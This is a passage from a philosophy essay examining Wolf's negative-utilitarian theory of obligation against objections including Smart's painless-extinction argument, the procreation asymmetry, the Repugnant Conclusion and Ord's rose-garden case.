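Muñoz prefers prerogatives, which can make an act permissible but don't count in its favour. He compares options two at a time. One option rules out another if the reasons for the first outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for the second. We can apply his method to the two gifts with made-up numbers.

| | Make nothing | Lesser gift | Greater gift |
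|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Prerogative | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The greater gift rules out the lesser one because 100 is more than 1 + 0. Giving nothing is still permissible because 100 is less than 0 + 150. So the lesser gift is wrong even though there is more reason to make it than to give nothing. Muñoz thinks we should expect such results when two independent factors determine what is permissible. He therefore rejects the assumption behind Horton's problem, that a wrong act is always worse than a permissible one.

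Dorsey thinks letting non-moral reasons make acts morally permissible has an unacceptable consequence. Gus inherits some money. He can buy a car, which would let him see his partner more often, or give the money to a charity and save ten lives. Most people would say he may buy the car. Stan wants the same car for the same reasons, but can get it only by beating up Jerry and taking his inheritance. Suppose it would be permissible to beat Jerry up if that were the only way to save ten lives. Then the moral reason not to beat him up is no stronger than the moral reason to save the ten. So if Gus's reasons for buying the car are enough to permit him not to save ten people, the same reasons should permit Stan to beat Jerry up, which is absurd.

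Muñoz answers that the weight of a prerogative depends on the alternative. The prospect of a new car can do a fair amount to justify spending money on yourself rather than on strangers, but very little to justify stealing.

Dorsey's own solution is to accept that the morally best act is always morally obligatory, but deny that people always have to do what morality requires. He calls an act supererogatory if it is morally better than what the agent has to do when all her reasons are considered. In his example, Rose, a comfortable retiree, gives up much of what she enjoys to support a struggling family. She does her moral duty, but refusing would not have been irrational. If your neighbour's delight gives you the strongest moral reason, then preparing the surprise is also a moral duty, though one you might reasonably decline.

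None of these solutions helps Wolf with the button. Portmore needs a non-moral reason against pressing it, Muñoz needs a prerogative, and Dorsey needs a burden that would make it reasonable to refuse. By stipulation, the case contains none of these. If the stranger's joy provides an ordinary moral reason, you must press the button. To deny this, Wolf has to say that the reason to promote happiness is a special kind that makes an act better but can't make it obligatory.

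Dreier proposes a very similar view. He distinguishes the point of view of justice, which determines what is wrong, from the point of view of beneficence, which determines only what is better. If the wind blows off a stranger's hat, fetching it is better from the point of view of beneficence but not required by justice, so it is optional. Dorsey objects that, on this view, if saving the soldier's comrades is supererogatory, it must also be a matter of beneficence, and so would remain optional even if the soldier could save them without sacrificing anything. Muñoz calls this the stock objection to "merely commendatory" reasons.

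Wolf can answer the objection better than Dreier can, because he classifies only the promotion of happiness as beneficence and treats preventing the comrades' agony as an obligation. But not every rescue relieves suffering. Suppose a contented hermit is asleep in a cabin that is filling with gas. He will die without pain, and nobody will miss him. You can shut off the gas by pressing a button. Nobody is miserable whether you press it or not, so on Wolf's two principles the rescue seems good but optional. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, insists that even philosophers who want to limit our duties to help must recognize a duty to save a life when doing so requires no sacrifice, and nearly everyone would agree.

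Wolf could count an early death as a form of ill-being, since he deliberately leaves that term undefined. He could also recognize a separate duty of rescue. Both responses are reasonable, but they mean that some benefits other than relief from suffering can create duties. We then need to know why the ten years of ordinary life that the hermit would lose can create a duty when ten years of joy cannot.

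Thomas Nagel may offer the beginnings of an answer, which Kagan examines. Nagel says that anyone has a reason to want a person's bad headache to stop, but if she badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, she has a reason to want to practise and other people have little or none. He suggests that this is because she chose her ambition and did not choose to mind the pain. Nagel's suggestion fits Wolf's theory only in part. Joy from a button is not a personal project, and Wolf can't say that other people have no reason to want it, because he ranks the happier of two outcomes as better when suffering is equal.

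### Reasons that require and reasons that only justify

A distinction drawn by the philosopher Joshua Gert lets us state Wolf's position more exactly. In *Requiring and justifying* (2003), Gert argues against giving each reason a single strength. A reason's requiring strength is its power to make an act obligatory, and its justifying strength is its power to make permissible an act that would otherwise be wrong or irrational. A reason can have much of one and little of the other. *Brute rationality* (2004) applies the distinction to what it is rational to do. Portmore reports that, according to Gert, the reason to save forty children from serious malnutrition has little or no power to make it irrational to refuse. Portmore disagrees, but the example shows how a reason could be good enough to act on without requiring us to act on it.

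Gert's distinction concerns rationality and does not separate suffering from happiness. But someone could use it to defend Wolf by saying that the reason to promote other people's happiness has no moral requiring strength. On this view, you may leave the button alone. The view does not settle how much justifying strength the reason has, which matters whenever the same effort could either create happiness or relieve suffering.

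The piano-playing dentist again has to choose between treating the toothache and giving the concert. Suppose she would enjoy neither task and both would tire her equally. Let R be the requiring strength of the reason to relieve the suffering, and J the justifying strength of the reason to create the happiness. She may give the concert only if J is at least as great as R. If R is 3 for a toothache and 500 for prolonged agony, there are three main possibilities.

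| How J grows as more people become happier | May happiness come before a toothache? | May it come before agony? |
|---|---|---|
| Without limit | Yes, if there is enough | Yes, if there is enough |
| Up to a ceiling of 10 | Yes, if there is enough | Never |
| Always less than R, however slight the suffering | Never | Never |

If J grows without limit, enough happiness can excuse leaving someone in agony, even though nobody ever has a duty to make contented people happier. So we could accept that promoting happiness is supererogatory and still reject any strict priority for relieving suffering. If J has a ceiling, we get a version of the lexical threshold view that applies to duties. The duty to relieve suffering has lexical priority only if J is always less than R.

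A version of Dorsey's argument about Stan can also be made against the two more permissive possibilities. Suppose the happiness of a large audience could justify leaving ten headaches untreated, and a doctor may give one patient a headache to spare ten others. By Dorsey's reasoning, the audience's happiness could then also justify giving someone a headache. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of these possibilities would have to say, as Muñoz does about Jerry, that what justifies not helping someone need not justify injuring someone.

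Wolf can't easily accept either of them. If he let the dentist give the concert, he would allow her to bring about what he considers the worse outcome, and not because the better one would demand more of her. He writes that the negative principle "instructs us to ignore those who are well-off" and attend to people who are badly off. This suggests that happiness cannot justify leaving even a toothache untreated, if the toothache counts as ill-being.

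But then giving the concert is wrong, not merely less good than treating the toothache. It is also wrong to spend the evening on the surprise for your neighbour if you could use it to relieve anyone's suffering, and wrong to spend it with the novel unless your own interests can defeat the duty. Wolf's example fits his theory only if there is no suffering we could relieve, which is rarely so. He says that we expect praise when we benefit our well-off friends, but in most actual cases his principles imply that we should have been helping someone else, unless friendship can defeat the duty.

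Most people are willing to feed the hungry before Nozick's utility monsters. This supports Wolf's view that we may give priority to reducing suffering, but by itself it doesn't show that we are required to.

### The agent's own happiness

Critics often complain that consequentialism demands too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection this way: a consequentialist must keep giving to people in need as long as they gain more than she loses, and she can never take a break from this duty. Wolf concedes that his view also faces this problem, even though it makes promoting happiness optional.

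In one respect, a lexical duty to relieve suffering demands more than classical utilitarianism. Suppose a violinist could cure a stranger's headache, one unit of suffering, only by giving up a career that would bring her 1,000 units of happiness. Without the career, she would be less happy but not miserable. A classical utilitarian would tell her to keep it, because she would lose far more than the stranger would gain. If the duty to relieve suffering has lexical priority and nothing else defeats it, she must give the career up.

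Case raises a further doubt about whether making the promotion of happiness optional lightens the burden. He argues that a theory is demanding if it implies that we have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things, whether or not it makes them duties. If the dentist has most reason to give an exhausting concert for a thousand contented people when nobody has a toothache, then having no duty to give it is little relief. To answer Case, Wolf would have to say that the dentist's reason to stay at home is at least as strong, even though the concert would have the better outcome.

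The natural remedy is to give the violinist and the dentist a prerogative to protect their own good. Wolf's theory has room for one because it is impure. The prerogative could also grow with the sacrifices a person has already made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this for someone who meets a long series of drowning children and would otherwise spend her whole life saving them. The more she has given up, the more the next child must stand to gain, relative to what she would lose, before she has to help again. She must still save a child if she would lose almost nothing by doing so.

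A prerogative of this kind lets an agent's own happiness justify leaving someone else's suffering unrelieved. The duty to relieve suffering then no longer overrides all happiness, although it may still override the happiness of third parties. This has a peculiar result if the dentist can also stay at home. Suppose her afternoon off has a prerogative of 10, and the reason to treat the toothache has a requiring strength of 3. She may stay at home, but she may not give the concert, even though it would entertain a thousand people. The concert would require as much sacrifice from her as treating the toothache, so she has no excuse for choosing it instead.

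This case has the same structure as Horton's, with the concert in place of saving one child. The concert is better than an afternoon on the sofa, since the toothache goes untreated either way, yet of the two only the sofa is permissible. Pummer's solution would allow the concert if she isn't going to treat the toothache, but it would still be wrong to choose the concert while she could treat it.

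If she loves performing, however, treating the toothache would be a greater sacrifice for her than giving the concert, so she may have a prerogative to play. Muñoz holds that prerogatives depend on comparing the sacrifices that two options involve in this way. But then her own enjoyment makes the concert permissible, and the enjoyment of the thousand people in the audience contributes nothing.

We could avoid this by letting the audience's happiness justify leaving the toothache untreated, but then we would have to give up lexical priority. We face this choice even if we call the concert supererogatory. The dentist then has no duty to perform when she can do nothing more about anyone's suffering, but as long as there is a toothache she could treat, she still needs to know whether other people's happiness can ever justify leaving it untreated.

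## Painless extinction and the decision to have children

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart argued that a duty to minimize suffering could require someone to destroy humanity. He imagined a ruler who controls a weapon that can kill the entire human race instantly and painlessly. Whenever the ruler used it, the people then alive would be spared some suffering they would otherwise have gone through before dying of natural causes. Using the weapon is therefore certain to reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought we would certainly regard this act as wicked.

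The argument applies even if most people are very happy, because the weapon would still spare them their remaining headaches. It doesn't depend much on painlessness, since Smart thought that the toothache and illness ahead of a man would usually far outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back". We can object to a single murder because of its side effects, such as the family's grief, the loss of a breadwinner and the disorder that would follow if people could kill freely. Smart replied that a state could control these by licensing murders. These side effects would not arise if everyone died at once.

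In practice, destroying humanity might not reduce suffering. Knutsson (2019) points out that it could make room for more wild animals, many of which suffer, with nobody left to help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. These are good reasons for an actual negative utilitarian to be cautious, but we can stipulate that the weapon permanently ends all sentient life.

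### Happiness in second place

Smart wrote about a principle concerned only with suffering, so one might hope that a theory that also values happiness would forbid the ruler from destroying humanity. Suppose the future would contain 1,000 units of suffering and a million units of happiness if the ruler did not use the weapon.

| | Use the weapon | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Future suffering (S) | 0 | 1,000 |
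| Future happiness (H) | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| H − S | 0 | 999,000 |
| H − 4S | 0 | 996,000 |
| Place in the lexical order | better | worse |

Classical utilitarians can condemn the ruler for the lost happiness, as Smart suggested. So can anyone who gives suffering a finite weight below 1,000. On the lexical ranking of outcomes, however, the million units make no difference, because the two futures contain different amounts of suffering. The amounts would be equal only if humanity's survival involved no suffering. In that case, a lexical negative utilitarian would have to spare humanity, but an absolute negative utilitarian could still choose whether to use the weapon.

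The distinction between obligation and beneficence doesn't justify sparing humanity either. If the ruler spares humanity for the sake of its happiness, he neglects a duty in order to do something optional. Even on the lexical threshold view, he should spare humanity only if no future suffering would cross the threshold, and the actual future will almost certainly contain agony that does.

### Three replies about killing

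According to Ord, Popper accepted that Smart's conclusion would probably follow if "minimize suffering" were the criterion of right action. But Popper had meant it as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. The ruler's plan also conflicts with the rest of Popper's political philosophy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, watch the results and correct their mistakes. Nobody would be left to correct the ruler's plan once it was carried out. In *Negative utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, thinks that a charitable reader should not take Popper to be a negative utilitarian at all.

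R. N. Smart anticipated part of this reply. He argued that we oppose tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and that the weapon would leave no one to suffer. He also thought that if the principles did conflict, anyone who took the duty to minimize suffering seriously would have to put it first. But Popper could value freedom and toleration for their own sake, and someone can take a principle seriously without letting it override all others.

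Popper's reply works as a defence of Popper, but it doesn't give him a distinctive theory of obligation, because a classical utilitarian who gives suffering practical priority can accept the same rule of thumb. J. J. C. Smart does so in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), partly because people agree more readily about evils than about goods. Smart writes that Jeremy Bentham and Mill might disagree about whether poetry is better than a simple game, but both would prefer an occasional visit to the dentist to chronic toothache.

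Wolf's theory of obligation is impure, so it allows ordinary moral reasons against murder, and he relies on these. They may include a side constraint, a prohibition that limits what people may do in pursuit of good results. But if the duty not to murder has a large, fixed weight, while the duty to relieve misery grows with the amount of misery, a long enough future will contain enough misery to justify using the weapon. To exclude this, Wolf needs one of the categorical requirements that he places at the most impure end of his range of theories. It is reasonable to believe that such a requirement forbids murdering everyone, but it is harder to apply when an act only might kill.

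A prohibition on killing also does not change the ranking of outcomes. The ruler may not use the weapon, but as far as well-being is concerned, the world would still be better if everyone died. Someone who learned that a natural disaster was about to kill everyone painlessly would have a reason to hope that nothing stopped it.

Knutsson instead asks whether the critics' own theories do any better, comparing negative utilitarianism with classical utilitarianism, which he calls traditional. In one example, ten billion people live in a paradise, each with a life worth 100 and no suffering. Someone can painlessly kill them all and replace them with ten billion others whose lives are worth 101. A classical utilitarian must approve, because the total rises by ten billion. Dale Jamieson described an argument of this kind in 1984, but Knutsson found that philosophers have barely mentioned it since,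 though they still cite Smart's.

A traditional utilitarian might find the replacement less objectionable because it creates so much happiness. Knutsson thinks the opposite, because he finds killing easier to justify when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to kill. These examples don't quite fit the ruler's case, since the animal benefits from its own death and the attacker threatens others, while most of the ruler's victims are neither suffering badly nor threatening anyone.

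Both sides have other defences. Some utilitarians say that a moral person would develop a character that kept her from killing. Knutsson replies that whether she aims to minimize suffering or to maximize well-being, killing everyone could still be the right act by her own standard, even if she couldn't bring herself to do it. He concludes that utilitarians can't use Smart's case as a reason to prefer the traditional theory to the negative one.

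This is a fair point against many of the critics, but it doesn't make the ruler's act any more acceptable. It is also awkward for people who rank happiness second. Knutsson's negative utilitarian cares only about suffering, and so has no reason to replace the people in paradise. A lexical negative utilitarian does, because the two populations are equal in suffering and the new one is happier, so she must kill everyone in both cases. On the split, replacing the first population would not be a duty, but it would be the better act unless something else forbids it.

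### Infertility instead of killing

We can now remove the killing. Knutsson notes that the philosopher David Heyd, who also objects that negative utilitarianism favours extinction, mentions only collective suicide and giving up procreation. Suppose a harmless virus is about to make every human being permanently infertile. Nobody will grieve over this, and the last generation will have everything it needs in old age. A scientist could easily stop the virus. If she lets it spread, everyone now alive will live out a normal life, and no one will come after them. (We can leave other animals aside.)

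The lexical ranking favours letting the virus spread, because this would prevent all later suffering, along with all later happiness. On the split, the scientist has a prima facie obligation to let it spread. A side constraint against killing can't defeat this obligation, because the virus doesn't make anyone die sooner.

Another constraint might apply, because people have a right to decide whether to have children. Someone who released the virus on purpose would violate that right even if nobody minded, and the scientist may also have a duty to protect it. But if there were no virus and everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would still come to an end. Nobody's rights would be violated, so rights don't explain why this would be a loss, if it would be one.

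The interests of people who already exist don't explain it either. Some might find their work less meaningful if no later generations would benefit from it. But on Wolf's view, a loss of happiness that doesn't make them miserable can't outweigh later misery. If the loss does make them miserable, their misery has to be compared with that of every generation that would have followed.

The most obvious explanation of why painless extinction would be bad is that future people would have enjoyed their lives. In his part of Smart and Williams's book, J. J. C. Smart considers Adam and Eve deciding whether to have a child. If they do, they will have a limitless succession of happy descendants, and if they don't, the human race will end with them. Smart finds the decision easy. Wolf can agree that the descendants' happiness would be good, but not that it obliges Adam and Eve to have a child or makes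 up for the misery of even one descendant.

The problem also arises without lexical priority, for the utilitarian described earlier who counts the misery of new people but not their happiness. She counts every unhappy descendant of Adam and Eve as a reason against having the child, but none of the happy ones as a reason in favour. Adam and Eve's own happiness does count, but over enough generations their descendants' misery will outweigh it.

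One could respond that there is nothing wrong with an ending everyone freely chooses. It is certainly less disturbing than the ruler's weapon, so Smart's case must be persuasive partly because it involves murder. Anyone who still thinks the childless ending would be a great loss has to give happiness more importance, count suffering differently, or find something other than well-being that the empty world would lack.

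### Two couples

The question looks different when only one child is involved. One couple knows that any child they conceive will have Tay-Sachs disease, which destroys the nervous system and usually kills in early childhood. Another couple knows that their child would have an excellent life. Most people think the first couple has at least a prima facie duty not to conceive, but that the second has no duty to have a child.

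Someone who must maximize total well-being cannot easily accept both judgements. If a child's misery is a reason not to create her, her happiness should be an equally good reason to create her. The maximizer can reply that raising a child is a burden, but the child's happiness would sometimes outweigh it.

| View | Child would be miserable | Child would be happy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize total well-being | The couple must not conceive. | The couple must conceive, unless it costs others more than the child gains. |
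| Lexical ranking of duties | The couple must not conceive. | The couple must conceive, if no misery results and total happiness rises. |
| Obligation-beneficence split | The couple must not conceive. | Conceiving is good, but the couple may decline. |

The split supports the common judgements. Having the sick child would add misery, which we should reduce under Wolf's negative principle, while having the happy child would add well-being, which is only a matter of beneficence. Wolf says that we may regard having the happy child as good, but that no one has even a prima facie obligation to have children. He is also reluctant to condemn parents who take a serious risk of passing on a disease, because people have a right to make these decisions themselves and outsiders rarely know enough to judge them harshly.

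Other philosophers explain the judgements through the value of outcomes. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, describes a Neutrality Principle inspired by Jan Narveson, on which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse if nobody else is affected. This explains why the couple needn't have the happy child. Taken literally, however, the principle also applies to the child with Tay-Sachs disease, whose existence surely makes the world worse. Wolf doesn't need such a principle, because on his view the couple has no duty to have the happy child even if that child would make the world better.

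The earlier button, which would give a contented stranger ten years of joy, was a problem for the split because many people think you would have to press it. Suppose instead that the button creates a happy child on a distant planet, where loving people will raise her. Pressing it requires no sacrifice, so the cost explanation implies that you must. Wolf's answer, that pressing it is good but optional, seems much more plausible here than it did for the stranger.

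This supports a difference between suffering and happiness only if the child's happiness is what makes the act optional. But the act may be optional because the child doesn't exist yet. If you don't press the button, nobody misses out, whereas the stranger misses out on ten years of joy. Ord suggests that some apparent support for negative utilitarianism comes from this kind of thought, and that people who have it might prefer a theory that denies value to creating happy lives but still values the happiness of people who exist.

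### Moments or whole lives

So far the happy child has had no suffering, but every real child will have some pain, if only a toothache. Whether this matters depends on how we count suffering. If we count by the moment, every painful hour adds to S, however good the rest of the life is, but if we count by the whole life, only people whose lives are bad overall add ill-being. Here are four children the couples might have, with hypothetical scores.

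| Child's life | Suffering | Happiness | Whole life | Duty not to conceive, by the moment? | Duty not to conceive, by the whole life? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 300 | 20 | −280 | Yes | Yes |
| Great hardship and great joy | 300 | 320 | +20 | Yes | No |
| Happy, with one toothache | 2 | 500 | +498 | Yes | No |
| Happy, with no suffering | 0 | 500 | +500 | No | No |

If we count suffering by the moment, the second couple has a prima facie duty not to have their happy child, because she would have a toothache. Nearly every couple would have such a duty, unless their child would prevent at least as much suffering as she experienced. The parents' right to decide might defeat this duty, but most people don't think the parents of a happy child need a right to excuse them for her toothache.

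Counting by the whole life restores the common judgements. Wolf often writes as if he counted this way, but it is hard to reconcile with his rejection of a single scale for happiness and suffering. The child with the toothache has a good life only if the good in it somehow makes up for the pain. So we have to allow some compensation within a life, even if we don't calculate it by subtraction as the table does.

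Wolf could accept that pleasure can outweigh pain within a life but deny that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain. Popper's remark that pleasure can't outweigh pain, "especially" another person's, would then apply only between people. This position is coherent but makes the priority of suffering much narrower. The child with 300 units of suffering has a life just above zero, so her parents have no duty to avoid having her. Once she exists, relieving her pain also has no special priority as long as her life remains good overall.

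A mixed rule would avoid this by counting whole lives when we decide whether to create someone, and moments when we decide how to treat people who exist. Parents could then have a happy child without wronging her and still have a duty to treat her toothache. This has some appeal, because a person in pain needs help now but may still be glad to have been born. However, the rule would conflict with a lexical ranking of outcomes by total suffering, because on that ranking the world is better without the child.

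The two ways of counting suffering also give different results for killing. A 30-year-old man's life so far might be worth −15, and the rest of it +40, for a total of +25. If we count suffering moment by moment, killing him painlessly reduces it if he has any pain ahead of him. But killing him adds 15 units of ill-being if we count by whole lives, because it leaves him with a bad life instead of a good one. This gives the ruler a new reason not to use the weapon, though the bad lives it would prevent in later generations could easily outweigh that reason.

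Infertility has no such drawback, because the man lives out his good years. Whole-life counting still favours letting the virus spread if even one future person would have a bad life and infertility does not make the life of anyone now alive bad. Its answer about having one child is acceptable, because a couple can reasonably expect their child to have a good life. The answer about humanity is different because nobody can reasonably expect this of every person who will ever live.

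### Where good lives begin

To count by whole lives, we need to know which lives are good. Wolf discusses this in response to the Repugnant Conclusion. As Parfit states it, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population whose members' lives are barely worth living would be better. This follows if we rank populations by their total well-being. Ten billion lives with a well-being of 100 each add up to 1,000 billion, so 1,001 billion lives with a well-being of 1 each have a higher total.

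Wolf's negative principle doesn't favor either of these populations, since neither contains any ill-being. His positive principle doesn't settle the matter either, because "increase well-being" could mean creating more people or having fewer but happier people. If it means increasing the total, the Repugnant Conclusion still follows as a claim about which outcome is better, though not about what anyone must do. Wolf's solution is to question what a barely good life is like. He suspects that people find the larger population repugnant because they imagine lives that are actually bad.

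The neutral level is the level of well-being at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. One proposal is that a life is barely good when the person is indifferent between living and suicide. Wolf answers that people in a terrible state may stay alive only because they are afraid of death. If you knew that your child would always be just well enough off not to commit suicide, this would be a strong reason not to have her. Using indifference to death as the test has a similar problem. Wolf also denies that a dull life with neither pleasure nor pain is neutral, because he thinks a boring life is a bad life, "just as Muzak is bad music".

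Wolf proposes a much higher standard. He counts a life as barely good if concern for the child's welfare would just fail to give you a reason against conceiving her. Because parents may want more than a barely good life for their own children, he suggests imagining someone else's child. If everyone in the larger population is at least this well off, he no longer finds its size repugnant.

This is plausible as a test of how good a life is, but it weakens the theory's explanation of the two couples, which was supposed to show why a child's misery creates a duty not to conceive while her happiness creates no duty to conceive. If "bad" partly means "bad enough to give us a reason not to conceive", we have already assumed half of the answer. Wolf also suggests setting the neutral level wherever it stops being repugnant to imagine enormous numbers of people living at that level. The Repugnant Conclusion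 then can't be repugnant, since any life that made it so would not count as good.

Raising the neutral level also increases the amount of ill-being in the world. Wolf accepts that we have a presumptive reason to improve lives that are merely dull. If his negative principle covers these lives, lifting a bored person to the neutral level takes priority over any amount of happiness for people already above it. Popper's observation about urgency offers little support for this priority, because a person whose life is merely dull may not appeal for help as a person in pain does.

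Critical level theories, which Greaves surveys, have a related difficulty. On these theories, a new person adds value only if her well-being exceeds a critical level, and only by the amount of the excess. Suppose the level is 20. Adding a hundred people with well-being of +10, each 10 below the level, reduces the value of the world by 1,000. Adding ten people at −30, each 50 below the level, reduces it by only 500. It would therefore be better to add ten miserable people than a hundred whose lives are worth living. Greaves calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion and notes that it gets worse as the critical level rises.

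Wolf would say that the hundred people don't have good lives, because he moves the neutral level itself. But if he raises it by 20 and adds up ill-being, a population of ten people in misery is still preferable to one of a hundred who are bored. He could avoid this by giving severe misery more weight, since he leaves open how to compare one person's ill-being with another's.

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point out that formal arguments have proved it impossible to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without rejecting something else. Wolf doesn't strictly avoid the conclusion, but he accepts a drawback to make it less repugnant.

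### The empty world

Parfit had foreseen this problem. He described a future with an enormous number of people, in which there are ten billion lives worth living for every person who suffers and has a life not worth living. The lives worth living fall slightly below what he called the Valueless Level, so they add no value. The bad lives still count against this future, so it is worse than one without any people. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion.

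Wolf presents the conclusion that an empty world would be better than one with ten billion people as an unwelcome consequence of a high neutral level. But his lexical ranking already commits him to the stronger claim that one bad life would make their world worse than an empty one, even if everyone else were blissfully happy. The high neutral level makes the comparison even less favourable to the ten billion, because Wolf treats Parfit's Valueless Level as the neutral level. Parfit allowed lives to be worth living without adding value, but on Wolf's view, if the ten billion are below the Valueless Level, their lives count as bad.

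Wolf accepts these implications. He says that from the perspective of minimizing misery, no world is better than the empty world, and any world with even one marginally bad life, such as the actual world, is worse. He doesn't find this especially absurd, because he thinks well-being matters because it is important to the people who have it. If a possible person never exists, nobody loses the happiness that person would have had.

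This defence is hard to reconcile with the rest of Wolf's theory. He also says that having a happy child can be good, and he uses well-being to rank outcomes that contain equal misery. If missing happiness isn't bad when there is nobody to miss it, it is unclear why a world with an additional happy person would be better. Perhaps happiness adds value when it exists but its absence is not bad. Even so, his ranking makes an empty world worse than a perfectly happy one, and this can't be because it is worse for anyone in it.

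Wolf also answers by appealing to values besides well-being, which his theory allows. An empty world would lack opportunities for nobility and virtue, for example, and Wolf sees no reason to subordinate such values to a theory about well-being. R. N. Smart similarly wrote in a footnote that conscious experience may be so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, though he thought the metaphysics of this feeling was odd.

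They could explain why the scientist should stop the virus, but not everything that people find objectionable about the empty world. *The Person Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* points out that we can usually set other values aside by assuming they are equal in the outcomes we compare. We can't do that if one world is empty and the other is full of virtuous people. But we can imagine a planet of contented creatures who are incapable of nobility or virtue, one of whom has a slightly bad life. Many people would still think it a pity if the planet were empty, and the creatures' happiness seems to be the reason.

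Wolf must also explain how these values can outweigh misery when happiness cannot. To justify preserving humanity, they would have to outweigh the misery of everyone in the future whose life is bad. If opportunities for virtue can do this, it seems arbitrary to say that no amount of love or joy can help. Opportunities for virtue could also count in favour of Policy B, whose 20 billion new people would have plenty of them. Wolf excludes this by stipulating that the choice has no other morally relevant effects. Without the stipulation, he would have to explain why such opportunities can justify allowing future misery but not leaving six billion people in misery now.

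## A pinprick in a happy world, and a patient who can barely be helped

The extinction cases are hard to judge without also judging killing, or the loss of people who never exist. Ord describes a case that involves neither. In a world full of love, excitement and joy, the only suffering will come when one woman carelessly pricks her thumb on a rose thorn. The pain is tiny, and she finds that the pleasure of smelling the rose outweighs it. You can spare her the prick, but only by taking away nearly everything that makes this world so happy. The same people would then live on muzak and potatoes, Parfit's example of a life with only mild pleasures. They would not suffer or miss the joy.

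Some made-up numbers show how the lexical rule applies.

| | Keep the joy | Prevent the prick |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering (S) | 1 | 0 |
| Happiness (H) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| H − S | 999,999 | 1,000 |
| Place in the lexical order | worse | better |

On the lexical ranking of outcomes, the world of muzak and potatoes is better. This alone doesn't oblige you to do anything, but it means an onlooker should hope for that world. On the lexical ranking of duties, you must prevent the prick. You must also prevent it on the obligation-beneficence split, unless something other than happiness defeats the duty.

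You would presumably violate people's rights by ruining their lives to spare someone a pricked thumb, and Wolf's impure theory can take account of that. But suppose a change in the weather is about to destroy both the rose bush and nearly all the joy, and you could stop it by lifting a finger. Doing nothing would violate nobody's rights, yet the split still forbids you to lift the finger, because you would save the thorn along with the joy.

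Ord uses a version without the thorn against absolute negative utilitarians, who are indifferent to whether the joy survives. He expects them to switch to the lexical view, on which happiness at least breaks ties. On the lexical ranking of duties, you would have to save the joy. On the split, saving it would be better, but you could let it vanish. This is the same problem as the costless button, but with a whole world's joy at stake.

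### Does the prick count?

A defender of lexical priority could deny that there is any suffering in the joyful world. In his critique of Ord's essay, Knutsson (2016) notes that several philosophers who emphasize suffering, including Jamie Mayerfeld, judge whether a person is suffering by their total experience at a given time. On this view, the woman isn't suffering if she smells the rose just as the thorn goes in and the experience is pleasant overall. But we can change the example so that she smells the rose a minute later.

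Counting by whole lives seems more promising. The woman has a wonderful life with or without the prick, so neither world contains any ill-being on this count. The lexical ranking of duties then requires you to keep the joy, and the split permits you to.

However, the problem returns if anyone has a life that is slightly bad. Arrhenius and Bykvist imagine an unhappy person whose life will have a total of −10 if humanity survives and −9.9 if it doesn't. The difference is a slight pain in her last minute. Everyone else would have a good life. If we rank outcomes first by the total ill-being in bad lives, we must prefer the end of humanity. If the same person were in Ord's garden, everyone else would have to give up their joy to spare her a thorn prick. Her life is bad, so she has a stronger claim to help than the woman in Ord's case, but it is hard to believe that her claim to be spared a prick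 is so strong.

### Accepting the verdict

Wolf knows that his theory has this kind of implication. He reports that some people find it counterintuitive that no amount of well-being could compensate for even an incremental increase in ill-being. He attributes this complaint to *Review Essay* (Rachels 1999), which discusses the anthology in which Wolf had set out his theory of obligation. He replies that intuitions "go both ways", and he accepts the implication, "counterintuitive or not".

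Wolf doesn't describe the intuitions that support his view, but Magnus Vinding offers some in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”*. Vinding suspects that much of the appeal of Ord's case comes from status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. Ord starts with the joyful world and asks whether we would "destroy" it and "force" people down. Vinding asks us to imagine instead that nobody exists yet and that we must create either a world where everyone is perfectly untroubled or one with great bliss where somebody gets hurt. He thinks it is then no longer obvious that we should choose the bliss.

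This does make the choice less clear, but it also changes the question, because people who don't exist can't miss out on joy. That is why many people, as we have already seen, think creating a happy child is optional. To remove the status quo but keep the people, suppose everyone in Ord's world is asleep and will wake with no memories, either to joy and a single thorn prick or to muzak and potatoes. Most people would still hope to wake to the joy, and presumably so would the woman who will prick her thumb.

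Vinding also warns that our judgment of the case may be influenced by how joy, knowledge and motivation help prevent later suffering, an effect Ord asks us to ignore. He adds that if ill-being includes frustrated preferences, taking away people's happiness could add more ill-being than the thorn does. Wolf's theory allows this, since he does not say what ill-being consists of. But the reply works only if the inhabitants mind losing their joy, and the sleepers who wake to muzak and potatoes need not know that there was anything to lose.

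Ord calls the lexical view "devastatingly callous", because the woman would be much worse off if she lost her joy along with the thorn. David Pearce answers, in a remark Vinding quotes, that you are callous only if you are indifferent to someone's suffering, not if you fail to make happy people happier. This fairly describes how we normally use the word, but it doesn't quite fit the case, since the agent who spares the woman the thorn also makes her life far less happy.

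A better reason to accept the verdict is that the alternatives also have implications that are hard to accept. If enough happiness can make up for a pinprick, we must either say that it can make up for any horror or explain at what point it no longer can. Someone who finds both options worse than the verdict about the rose garden could reasonably keep the lexical view and accept what it implies about thorns. They would be choosing the theory with the least bad implications, which gives no reason to think the verdict about the thorn is attractive in itself.

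### The patient who can barely be helped

In the rose garden, a single act ends all suffering, and people can then pursue happiness as they please. But a city might have one incurable patient in constant, severe pain, while nobody else suffers. Each million the city spends on him lowers his pain by a thousandth of a unit. The same million could pay for a school, an orchestra or a park, which would bring the contented residents 1,000 units of happiness.

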